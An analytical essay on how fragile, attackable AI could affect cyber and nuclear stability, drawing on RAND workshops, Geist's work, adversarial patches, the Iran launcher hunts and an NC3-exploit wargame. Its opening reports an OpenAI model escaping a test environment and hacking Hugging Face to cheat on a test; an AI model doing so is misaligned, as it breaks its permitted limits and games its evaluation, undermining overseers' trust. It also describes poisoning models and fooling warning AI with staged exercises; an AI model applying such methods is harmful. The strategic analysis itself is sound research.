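Hoffman's first assumption was that machine learning could provide sophisticated, automated defence on a large scale. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives a reason to expect this: computer networks generate useful training data in normal operation, and programs can create more by playing against themselves. An incident in 2026 provided some evidence. An OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*,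 Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost instantly with the help of AI agents. However, the agents did not keep the intruder out, and the incident does not show how well they would work against an attacker who had stolen a copy of them and prepared for months.

His second assumption was that the known ways of attacking machine learning would keep working. They mostly have, as tests by Nasr and colleagues showed, although the best-protected commercial models now take far more effort to break.

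Hoffman considers what would happen if this changed. If AI defences became robust, B would have less need to inspect A's tools, but A would have more reason to sabotage B's model during development, because it could no longer count on finding a flaw later. If AI defences stayed weak, A could wait and look for a flaw when it needed one, but B would be more eager to spy on A. In both cases, one side would have a motive to break in.

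Hoffman did not discuss how the spread of general-purpose models changes the argument. If B's defensive agents run on a model that anyone can download, A can practise attacking it on its own systems. A would still lack B's instructions and tools, but it would not need to steal the model. However, poisoning a popular model could now open many networks to attack at once, including those of neutral countries and perhaps A's own. Hoffman warns that someone else could find and exploit such a backdoor, so a cautious state might choose not to plant one.

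### Early intrusion and early attack

Hoffman's argument best explains why states would break into each other's networks in peacetime. Intrusion takes far fewer resources than war, both sides have a motive, and rivals already do it. An article in Lawfare argues that the main cyber powers all regard offence as vital and are caught in a spiral as a result. AI defences would give them another reason to break in early.

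The incentive to break in early is much weaker as an explanation of why a state would start a war. Once state A has a reliable way through state B's defences, A no longer needs to hurry unless it learns that B is about to close that route. Even then, a tailored attack that might fail on its first use would rarely justify starting a war unless A's leaders already expected war.

The greater danger may come from B. A's intruders can stay dormant for years, but if B discovers them during the standoff, it has to decide within hours whether its defences still work. B might assume that A is about to attack, and so fire first while its own missile crews can still see their targets. CSET recommends using several different systems and backing them up with tools that do not depend on machine learning. If B could switch to a simpler defence that the intruders had never touched, it could take the suspect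 model offline and have time to find out what they had done.

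## Missile tracking and nuclear warning

In the examples so far, B has relied on a fragile AI system, which gives A a reason to act early. Suppose instead that A uses a fragile AI system to find B's nuclear missiles. If B can fool it, B has less to fear from a surprise attack and less reason to fire first. A weakness in AI could therefore make a nuclear rivalry more stable or less stable, and a set of workshops in 2017 produced arguments for both.

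### The RAND workshops

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops where RAND asked specialists how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. The first, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The group discussed imagined crises, such as one in which Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw. The second, in San Francisco, had 19 participants, of whom seven worked on AI, five on national security and three on both. The third, in Arlington, had 15 participants who mostly worked on nuclear or AI policy, including officials from the US Army and the State Department. All the evidence from these workshops is expert opinion, since nobody tested an AI system.

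Participants agreed that AI could undermine nuclear stability but not on how. Geist and Lohn sort their views into three camps. "Complacents" thought that finding hidden missiles, or judging when to escalate, would remain too hard for AI because there is too little data and decoys are too good. "Alarmists" feared that AI would make nuclear forces vulnerable, and some would never let an algorithm near a nuclear decision. Alarmists also pointed out that a tracking system that doesn't work can still frighten a rival who believes it does. "Subversionists" focused on an enemy's ability to hack or trick the AI. Geist and Lohn suspect that Complacents were underrepresented, because the engineers who came cared more about AI safety than most of their colleagues do.

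The sharpest disagreement, in San Francisco, was over whether AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another group, which included an expert on neural networks that generate realistic fakes, concluded that states could use such methods to keep their launchers hidden. The policy specialists in Arlington preferred the more conventional defence of attacking the sensors and communication links that supply the AI with data.

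### Opposite conclusions from the same weakness

Nuclear powers put missiles on trucks and trains to make them hard for an enemy to track. AI that quickly combined satellite images, radar and intercepted signals could make tracking them easier, and so make it more practical to launch a counterforce attack, which targets a rival's weapons and command systems, not its cities. A state that feared such an attack might build more missiles or, in a crisis, fire the ones it had. But Geist and Lohn argue that if the state was confident it could hide its launchers from the AI, it would trust its second-strike force again and the rivalry would be stable.

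The same weakness has the opposite effect on a system that warns of attack. Suppose B uses AI to recognise incoming missiles or to advise its leaders on retaliation. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker that believes it has found a pattern of launches and flight paths that B's AI will classify as safe during a real attack. The attacker may not need to break into B's computers. It could set a false precedent in B's training data through its own behaviour, for example by holding the same large missile exercise every autumn until B's AI treats it as routine.

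The incentive to strike first therefore depends on whether the fragile system threatens or protects a deterrent. It also depends on which side knows about the flaw, as the table shows.

| Who knows of the flaw | A's AI tracks B's missiles | B's AI warns B of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's owner | A has no faith in a first strike, but B still fears one | B can add a backup, but may be nervous in a crisis |
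| Only the rival | B feels safe, but A may attack in the false belief that it can disarm B | A may expect to strike unanswered, and B takes no precautions |
| Both | A has no faith in a first strike, and B does not fear one | A may expect to strike unanswered, and B may plan to fire early |
| Neither | A may attack in false confidence, and B may fire early out of fear | Nobody exploits the flaw, but the system may fail anyway |

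If A's missile-tracking AI is fragile, B can be fully reassured only when both sides know this. B would therefore like A to doubt the system, but cannot point to a particular flaw without helping A fix it.

The table also covers owners who trust a bad system. Geist and Lohn consider such trust especially harmful when the AI gives advice. They expect that once an AI can play parts of a military wargame better than people, commanders will value its suggestions at least as highly as a human adviser's. Yet no one has fought a nuclear exchange, so the AI would have learned about nuclear war entirely from simulations and exercises.

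People tend to trust a machine that is nearly always right. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its bad advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly concludes from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

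A warning system can also report an attack that isn't happening. In 1983 a Soviet system showed American missiles on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system didn't use machine learning, but Horowitz worries that a future Petrov might defer to an AI, or that a state that trusted its AI completely might employ fewer watch officers. A would not want to cause such a false alarm, since B might respond by firing missiles at A, but a third party might want to.

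### How sure an attacker would have to be

The earlier calculation about war and peace also applies to a nuclear first strike. Let *p* be A's chance of preventing retaliation. The gain is what A wins if B cannot retaliate, and the loss is what A suffers if B does, both compared with continued peace. By the same reasoning as before, striking pays only if

*p* > loss / (gain + loss).

The earlier values, a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, again give a threshold of 91%. The threshold rises to 99% with a loss of 1,000, which is more realistic if B's missiles can destroy A's cities. As before, it falls if A's leaders are convinced that B will attack them anyway.

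If A fools B's warning AI, B cannot launch before A's missiles land, but it can usually still retaliate with whatever survives, and missile submarines at sea do not need a warning to survive. The deception helps A most if B depends on vulnerable missiles in silos and plans to launch them while under attack. Geist and Lohn argue that Russia has moved in this direction. Its leaders once expected mobile missiles to be safe, but fear of American tracking seems to have led them to reinvest in large silo-based missiles that they might have to launch during an attack. If so, a state that fears tracking AI may come to rely more on its warning systems, which would make a flaw in them much more dangerous.

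A also has no good way to test its deception. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from past trials. Under this rule, nine successes in nine trials give an estimate of 10/11, or about 91%. A would need about 99 successes in a row to reach a threshold of 99%, but it cannot run even one full trial against B's real warning system, because that would mean firing missiles at B. It could test the deception on an imitation, but the Go adversary rarely beat programs it had not trained against. Even a perfect attack on the AI might fail if a separate radar or a sceptical officer raised the alarm.

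An adviser who told A's leaders that an untested trick was 99% certain to work would be guessing. Leaders may still be overconfident, and a wargame has explored what players do with an exploit against nuclear command.

B's deception can be far less reliable. Suppose B has 20 mobile launchers and its camouflage gives each one only a 20% chance of surviving A's attack. If the chances are independent, at least one launcher still has a 98.8% chance of surviving. If A counts retaliation from a single launcher as the full loss of 100, it needs a 99.5% chance of destroying each one to reach the 91% threshold. The chances would not be independent if every launcher used the same camouflage and A learned to see through it, so B would do better to hide its launchers in several different ways.

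### A deadline measured in minutes

Even if an AI identified every launcher, the launchers could move before weapons reached them. Geist and Lohn cite RAND modelling of how many warheads are needed to be sure of destroying one launcher truck, given how far it could drive while the weapons were in flight. With ballistic missiles from a submarine ten minutes away, it would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. With nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby, it would take one or two. Even conventional weapons might be enough from a few minutes away, and A could threaten to use those much more credibly.

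Horowitz adds that A would have to track all of B's launchers at once and get their positions to its missile crews before the launchers moved. If A managed this, it would have only minutes to act, and Geist and Lohn expect that the short window would put pressure on A to strike. A would face this deadline even if its AI had no flaws, because the launchers move. B, seeing A's weapons gather near its borders, might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

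For this reason, Geist and Lohn think missile-tracking AI that nearly works may be more dangerous than AI that already works. It gives A a reason to gamble and B a reason to worry, and neither can be sure of the result.

### Geist's case for deception

Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) develops the Subversionists' more hopeful argument. Geist expects AI to help those who hide more than those who search, because it makes convincing fakes easy to produce. He calls the tools for this kind of deception "fog-of-war machines". According to Insight Turkey's review of the book, they include doctored images, false radar and radio signals, and physical objects built to trick AI classifiers. A state would use them to give everything its rival's sensors picked up several plausible explanations. Geist thinks the methods that might find a submarine are also the best ones for concealing it.

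Geist also argues that more sensors will not solve the searcher's problem. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains Geist's two reasons. First, some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it. To decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory that the data alone cannot supply. The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many different arrangements of launchers could fit the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule some of these out, but each reading must be reconciled with all the others, and in the worst case the computing required grows faster than anyone can supply it. The answer may then arrive too late to be useful because the launchers have already moved.

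Lin admires the book but notes two limits to the argument about computing. It applies to the worst case, and real battlefields may usually be easier. A searcher may also accept an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing to find. These objections are serious if the difficulty arises by chance, but weaker if B is looking for the arrangements that confuse A most. An approximate answer may be good enough for an ordinary air campaign but not for a first strike that must leave B no missiles.

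Lin gives particular weight to Geist's point that B would adapt as A learned to find its missiles. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower, jammed the radar and dropped chaff. B also knows its own forces better than A does, so it can simulate A's attack and test countermeasures, while A has to plan without knowing how B will respond. This supports the earlier calculation, in which the side that needs the more reliable deception has worse opportunities to test it.

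However, fog-of-war machines could also hide preparations for a first strike. If B cannot tell an exercise from an attack, it might launch on ambiguous evidence. According to Insight Turkey's reviewer, Geist accepts that new technology may make the strategic environment less stable. The reviewer criticises the book for saying little about regions such as South Asia and offering no specific policies for managing a crisis. The regional gap matters because a small nuclear power may have few launchers and little land to hide them in.

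Geist's argument also depends on what A believes. Good camouflage protects B's missiles once an attack begins, but it prevents the attack only if A suspects that it hasn't found them all. A leader who trusted a convincing but incomplete map of B's launchers might order a strike that was bound to fail.

### Patches, tires and decoys

Some of the tricks in Geist's argument already exist. *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) notes that an AI is surprisingly easy to trick when an adversary controls some of what it sees, such as the paint on a vehicle. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites research on "adversarial patches", printed patterns designed to confuse image recognition. In some of these experiments, researchers put patches on a car's roof or on the ground around it, and software that searches overhead images failed to detect the car.

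The experiments show that a physical pattern can hide a vehicle from this kind of software. They are weaker evidence that a pattern could hide a missile launcher, because a military could also search with radar and heat sensors, and a pattern designed for cameras may not change how a truck appears on either.

Russia's use of tires on its bombers shows that an armed force will try such methods in war, but not how well they work. When the tires appeared, The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* described their effectiveness as unknown. Schuyler Moore's later remark about the tires, reported by The War Zone, included no test results and mainly concerned how quickly a military can respond. If retraining a model to recognise planes with tires takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and the model will fail again.

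Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on airfields and of a submarine at a naval base, presumably to attract missiles. As recognition improves, decoys have to become more realistic. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, warned that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone, and that a good decoy would also have to imitate the aircraft's signature and daily routine.

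### The hunt for Iran's launchers

The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 are the best recent test of whether a modern military can find mobile missiles. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and public reports do not separate AI's contribution from that of drones, satellites and spies, so the wars are better evidence about hiding missiles in general than about fooling AI.

Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran's missile launchers offers some evidence against Geist's view. Launcher hunts in the two American-led wars against Iraq had limited results, but the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, quoted in Hvylya's *Israel Claims 300 Missile Launchers Destroyed*, considers Israel's campaign arguably the first to hit launchers on a large scale. Israel estimated that it had destroyed 50 to 60% of Iran's 200 to 250 launchers, but The Insider reported visual confirmation of only 60, another estimate of 20, and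 evidence that some of the targets were decoys.

In 2026, the American AI-enabled Maven system helped the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That total covers targets of every kind, so it does not measure how well Maven found hidden launchers. *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes how Iran dispersed its launchers and hid them in barns, in thickets and under bridges. A crew that drove into the open to fire had minutes to escape the drones overhead.

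By March 11, Israel's military believed that about two-thirds of Iran's missile launchers were gone (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). Two days later, *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that another week of bombing had barely changed the number. In early April, American intelligence estimated that about half of the launchers had survived, including those that strikes had buried but not destroyed (Kogan, 2026, *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*).

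Two of the world's most capable air forces therefore left between a third and a half of Iran's launchers intact after weeks of attacks. If a nuclear-armed state with 20 launchers did as well, it would have at least six left. It might do better, because Iran's crews kept coming out of hiding to fire, whereas a nuclear force could stay hidden until it received an order to retaliate. But an attacker with nuclear weapons could destroy a launcher without knowing exactly where it was. So far, the record favours the side hiding its launchers when the attacker must find all of them, although Iran's launchers survived more because of hiding places such as barns and bridges than because AI was fooled.

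### Which states would rely on fragile AI

Horowitz's main hypothesis is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to use AI in risky ways in its nuclear systems. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for making AI central to US nuclear systems. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo, which Horowitz connects to its conventional inferiority. Vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting.

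If the hypothesis is right, fragile warning AI will tend to appear where it can do the most harm. A state with a few exposed missiles might lose them all if its warning system failed, and the same exposure gives it a reason to automate. An attacker would gain little by causing such a failure in a state with submarines safely at sea, because that state can survive it. But the evidence is limited, as Horowitz acknowledges, and a government that fears an attack may also be especially unwilling to trust a machine.

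AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) doubts that any government will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Its main argument is that political leaders do not give away their most important decisions. It also cites the difficulty of protecting AI from manipulated inputs and the lack of data from nuclear wars, along with the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, which calls for human control, and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi. On this account, the known fragility of AI is a safeguard because it keeps AI out of launch decisions. The safeguard does not cover AI that only advises or sorts radar data, which could still mislead the people in charge.

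AI could also improve warning systems. Horowitz suggests that software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to check whether the warning was real, and that a little distrust of a good algorithm would help them catch its errors.

Horowitz describes a cycle of trust in which the danger is greatest at the start. Participants in the RAND workshops also thought the riskiest time would be just after AI made something new possible. Experience may be slow to correct misplaced trust. As far as anyone knows, no one exploited KataGo's weaknesses during three years of public use, and a nuclear warning system will hopefully never face the real attack that might expose a similar flaw.

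### Giving the algorithm to the rival

Geist and Lohn suggest that B could give A a copy of any AI it used to advise its leaders on escalation, a remedy they call highly optimistic. A could then run its own plans through the copy to see which ones would lead the AI to recommend retaliation. This could prevent a war caused by A misjudging what B would tolerate.

They acknowledge two risks in giving A a copy of B's program. A might use it to find the exact point at which B would retaliate and then do everything short of that, or A might look for ways to fool the program. They respond with a principle from cryptography, that a system should be designed to stay secure even if the enemy has a copy. B should assume that spies will steal the program anyway, and if it is robust enough to withstand that, sharing it adds little risk.

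The Go experiments make this standard look very hard to meet. Researchers could practise against KataGo without limit, which let them beat it even after repeated attempts to repair it. Sharing the program would give A the same opportunity. The best protection against a first strike based on deception is that A cannot test its trick, but with a copy A could practise until it reached the required 91 or 99%. B would still have other sensors and human judgment, but A's leaders might become much more confident.

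The benefits are also uncertain. A could not easily verify that B's leaders used the same version, or that they would follow its advice in a real crisis. If B retrained the program, it would have to share the new version or leave A relying on an outdated copy. B might get much of the benefit by telling A which actions it would not tolerate, without handing over anything that A could attack.

Horowitz recommends more modest measures. Countries could promise that humans will decide on any nuclear launch, or agree to exchange information about accidents involving autonomous weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for naval incidents under their Incidents at Sea Agreement. But a state that doubts it would survive a first strike may refuse to give up automatic retaliation, and sharing safety information may help a rival build better weapons.

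Geist and Lohn also propose that states agree not to station weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of each other's mobile missiles. This would give launchers more time to move after A's AI had found them, however capable the AI was. Inspectors or satellites could check for missile batteries near a border, so neither side would have to disclose anything about its algorithms. Submarines would be much harder to monitor.

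## A wargame that gave players an exploit against nuclear command

A state would be most tempted to strike first if it believed it could stop its rival from retaliating at all. An exploit against the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems by which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use, seems to make that possible. Most work on such exploits is theoretical, but one large wargame put people in roughly the position of A's leaders and recorded what they did. The players' exploit was an ordinary cyberattack, so the results apply to AI only if leaders would think about an attack on AI in the same way.

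### The cyber commitment problem

Nuclear weapons deter partly because their owner can reveal them without making them much less effective. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés, and knowing about the missiles did not help anyone stop them. But if a state describes an exploit in enough detail to convince a rival, the rival can repair the flaw. If the state stays vague, the rival cannot tell the threat from a bluff. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) calls this the cyber commitment problem and concludes that exploits are far better for winning a war than for deterring one.

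Secrecy also leads the two sides to disagree about who has the advantage. Suppose A believes its exploit has a 95% chance of preventing retaliation. With the earlier values, a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, that is above the 91% threshold, so A sees no need to back down. B thinks the chance is close to zero, expects A to back down, and keeps escalating. If A revealed the exploit, B would have a reason to compromise, but B would also start repairing its system, and A might lose its advantage before they reached an agreement.

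In this example, B overrates its position because A's exploit works. But A can't test the exploit on B's real command system, so A may be wrong too. Each side would then think it is stronger than it is, and might discover the mistake only by fighting.

Gartzke and Lindsay sort the possible results of a crisis by whether A has compromised B's NC3 and by what B notices.

| What B notices | A has not compromised B's NC3 | A has compromised B's NC3 |
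|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War is likely, because only A knows that B's deterrent is broken |
| An intrusion it cannot fix | A can bluff B into concessions, or B may attack early | A can force concessions, or B may attack early |
| An intrusion it fixes | B trusts A less, because of a false alarm | B's deterrent works again, but B trusts A less |

Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about a successful intrusion that the target does not notice. They expect this mainly between unequal states, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger state is better at breaking in and the weaker one is worse at detecting it. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but notes that getting in is difficult in practice. Gartzke and Lindsay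 think the overall effect is to slightly increase a risk that is already very small.

The commitment problem has exceptions. If A has hidden malware in hardware that B cannot replace for weeks, A could reveal the malware and demand concessions. A would have to back up the demand quickly, for example by moving forces into the area, and B could abandon the bargain once it had replaced the hardware.

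Gartzke and Lindsay also explain why an exploit against NC3 tends to be accompanied by other attacks. They discuss CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet command just before an attack. An East German intelligence officer had obtained documents on it. They argue that disruption alone would have achieved little, because the Soviet Union would have recovered and expected a strike to follow. Its repairs would also have made much of the intelligence behind the operation useless. The attacker would therefore have only one chance to destroy the missiles, while the disruption lasted.

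### How the game worked

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame played between May 2018 and May 2020 by 580 players in 115 teams. The researchers held sessions in the United States, Thailand, Norway and Argentina, and one online. The players ranged from students to a former head of state, and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience.

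Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faces an equally powerful, nuclear-armed "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State, claims to rule the region, and says it will defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State and mobilises its nuclear forces, and players learn that it is considering using them first. For each scenario, teams wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions, and every player then answered a survey.

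The teams received different intelligence about NC3. Some had an exploit against Other State, some had a vulnerability of their own, some had both and some had neither. The exploit card described "a new cyber exploit/access to attack Other State's NC3" that had "a high probability of success" and "cuts off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks". The exploit would be "effective for an undetermined amount of time", and it was "unclear how long this exploit/access against NC3 will exist". It was "relatively covert", but Other State might eventually trace it. The vulnerability card used nearly the same words to describe an exploit that Other State had against Our State, and added that it was unclear how to fix the problem.

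The cards changed only what the players believed, because no umpire decided whether an exploit worked and no other team played Other State. This makes the game an unusually direct test of how belief in a rival's weakness affects decisions.

### What teams did with an exploit

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, but some put their nuclear forces on alert, meaning at higher readiness to launch. In the second scenario, nuclear use was still uncommon, and every team that chose it had an exploit.

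| Team's cards | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyberattack on NC3, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30% (both groups without an exploit) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30% (both groups without an exploit) | 0% |

Schneider and colleagues report no significance tests in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, but the group sizes allow a rough check. In the second scenario, 21% of the 24 exploit-only teams is five, and 11% of the 26 teams with both cards is about three. If having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all eight teams would be among the 50 with an exploit and none among the 47 without would be only about 0.4%. The difference between five and three could easily be luck. So could the difference in nuclear alerts in the first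 scenario, since a gap of that size in that direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

The game is therefore good evidence that believing in a very powerful exploit can make nuclear use more likely, but poor evidence of how much. Five of the 24 exploit-only teams used nuclear weapons, so the true rate for such teams could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%.

Many more teams planned attacks on Other State's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons of their own. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about counterforce in their plans. Of these, 20 would use only a cyberattack on NC3, 19 would combine one with other attacks such as air strikes or special forces raids, and four would attack without a cyberattack. One exploit-only team planned to disable Other State's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force it to surrender.

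Gartzke and Lindsay's argument about CANOPY WING would predict this combination. An exploit that only delays a launch is much more useful to a state that can destroy the missiles before the delay ends. Such an exploit can therefore lead a state to bomb its rival's nuclear forces, even if hacking them alone would not have started a war.

### Why they used it when they did

In the first scenario, 45% of exploit-only teams used the exploit, and many of those that held back said they were saving it. When the stakes rose in the second scenario, 82% used it. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, waiting for higher stakes is the better choice when an exploit's owner expects it to last, but these teams waited even though nobody could tell them how long theirs would last.

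The survey also asked players why they had used the exploit. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* lists concern that the exploit would not exist later in the crisis as one possible answer, which is the most direct form of the first-mover incentive. But the most common answer in both scenarios was the wish to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Most players seem to have used the exploit because of what it could do rather than because they might lose it.

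However, the game could not measure the effect of a deadline, because every exploit card listed the same uncertain lifetime. In a better test of A's problem, the organizers would tell half the teams that their exploit will stop working next week and the other half that it will last for years.

Many players also considered a cyberattack on NC3 less provocative than other options, partly because it was covert. But in the same game, a team with both cards authorised its lower commanders to answer a successful attack on its NC3 with nuclear weapons. If an opponent had hacked that team's NC3, thinking it a mild step, the result could have been nuclear war.

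### What teams did about a vulnerability

Players who knew their own NC3 was vulnerable mostly became more cautious. Among those without an exploit, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability restrained their nuclear use. In the second scenario, teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on nuclear alert. Some players doubted that their weapons would work. No team cited fear of a cyberattack in its plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

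Gartzke and Lindsay had left open how a state would react to an intrusion it could not fix. It might attack while it still could, or accept that it was weaker than it had thought and seek a compromise. The players' reactions were closer to compromise. B might react similarly if it learned that its AI had a flaw, although real leaders would have more to lose than a three-hour game can convey.

But teams that were cautious about using nuclear weapons were not always cautious in how they controlled them. Some gave lower commanders advance authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation, so that Other State could not prevent retaliation by cutting off the leadership. These measures were not among the 16 listed actions, so the teams had to think of them themselves. Schneider and colleagues write that many teams did so, but give no number. One team would have announced that every nuclear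 site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority after a nuclear attack or if Our State lost the war.

Delegation reduces the pressure to fire early, because an attack on the capital no longer prevents retaliation. It also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, since fewer people have to agree and they may have less information. An automated system could make the problem worse if an attacker could fool the AI that detects attacks.

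Delegation could also make the exploit dangerous for A to use. If B's submarine captains have orders to fire when they lose contact with the capital, cutting their communications could cause the retaliation that A hoped to prevent. This would deter A only if A knew about the orders. Some teams understood this and planned to announce their new arrangements. Gartzke and Lindsay make the same point with *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but has not yet told the Americans about it.

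### Overconfidence and fear

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an exploit is more dangerous than fear about a vulnerability. But a team that trusted its exploit was not necessarily overconfident, because its card listed a high probability of success and the team may simply have believed its intelligence service.

The teams that believed more than their cards told them are better evidence. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit planned a cyberattack on NC3 anyway, although their cards said they had "no access to Other State's NC3". Their form listed such an attack as an option, so some may have ticked it without much thought, but others built their whole plan around it. Teams with a vulnerability made a similar error. Many planned to patch it or show that their NC3 was resilient, although nobody knew where the flaw was.

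Fear also seems to have mattered more than the rates of nuclear use suggest. One team with both cards wrote, "We must assume our NC3 system is compromised", and decided to attack Other State's NC3 to buy time. Schneider and colleagues found that many teams in this group felt pressure to use the exploit because of their own vulnerability. This resembles the "use-'em-or-lose-'em" pressure that B might feel about its AI, except that these teams used a cyberattack rather than a missile.

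The vulnerability held some of these teams back at first. In the first scenario, they used the exploit about half as often as exploit-only teams, and 23% of their players said the vulnerability had restrained their use of cyberattacks. In the second scenario, 92% of the teams used the exploit. The threat of retaliation in kind seems to have deterred some teams while the crisis was mild, but stopped working when players thought a nuclear attack might be close.

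Discussion within the teams also restrained players. One player who acted as head of state reported that colleagues had "overruled and impeached" them for trying to use nuclear weapons. Another wanted to disable Other State's ability to retaliate and then launch a nuclear attack, but the rest of the team refused. A leader who decides alone, or whose advisers all believe the exploit would work, would not face this restraint.

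### From the game to a real decision about AI

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit unrealistically strong. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how crises develop, and a near-perfect exploit that made no difference would have strongly supported that finding. The exploit did make a difference, so the game leaves open whether a more realistic one would. They note that a state could be this vulnerable only if its NC3 were highly centralised and had few backups.

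A's exploit in the standoff over the strait is much weaker than the one in the wargame. It would blind a conventional targeting system for six hours and leave B's nuclear forces untouched. A should also be less sure of it, since the Go experiments showed that even a very successful attack on an AI can fail against a slightly different version. A's leaders might see this and discount their cyber unit's promises, but some of the wargame's players trusted exploits they did not have.

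The situation in the game was also more desperate than A's, because by the second scenario Other State had already invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons. The game can suggest how an exploit affects a war already under way, but it provides little evidence about whether an exploit would lead a state at peace to start one. The two states were also equally powerful, and in the survey at least 40% of players said they would have used more cyber operations against a stronger or a weaker rival.

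Because no one played Other State, the game could not test the central claim of the cyber commitment problem, that the unsuspecting side will refuse to back down. Teams also made only one set of decisions in each scenario and never learned the consequences. Schneider and colleagues note that many plans included instructions for responding to particular moves by Other State, so the players were at least thinking ahead. In a later series, *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, Schneider had teams of three to five players make two moves, and varied the structure of early-warning networks and the cyber flaws in nuclear platforms.

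Only 16% of players had specific nuclear expertise and 15% had specific cyber expertise. This matters less than it might seem, because some experts in both fields also used the exploit and real leaders are not always experts. But a real cabinet would have had weeks of briefings, and officials whose job was to ask how the cyber unit knew that its exploit would work.

### An experiment on knowledge of a rival's AI

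The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, ran two related exercises in 2023 that did concern AI. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience managed a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. All received the same information about the military balance. One group also received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was told these were unknown.

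In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24, and the groups' choices did not differ to a statistically significant degree. More than 60% of the players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic and military measures. But with so few players, the exercises could have detected only a large difference. CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely only after fighting has begun.

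That appears to conflict with the larger wargame, in which uncertainty made teams more careful. But those teams doubted whether their own nuclear weapons would work, which is a good reason not to rely on them, while the CSIS players were unsure what their rival's systems could do. Some worried that the rival's AI might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, and the group without an estimate put more effort into diplomacy to reduce the uncertainty.

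CSIS also warns against blinding a rival so completely that it triggers a "dead hand", an automated system for nuclear retaliation. Some teams in the larger wargame proposed building such a system to protect themselves from a cyberattack, which suggests the danger is plausible. But the CSIS exercises varied only what players knew about the rival's AI and didn't test how believing they could hack or fool it would affect their decisions.

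### Designing networks that give an attacker less confidence

If an attacker's confidence is the main danger, B can reduce it by changing how its command system works. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* links that confidence to whether a network depends on a few large hubs and whether nuclear and conventional forces share it.

Schneider expects deliberate nuclear attacks to be most likely when a state has a few hubs that serve only its nuclear forces, because an attacker then knows what to hit and what effect it will have. If conventional forces use the same hubs, an enemy may attack them to win a conventional battle and unintentionally threaten the nuclear deterrent. A network of many small, shared parts is harder to disable, but its complexity makes accidents more likely. A network of many small parts reserved for nuclear forces would be the most resilient, but also the most expensive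 and least efficient.

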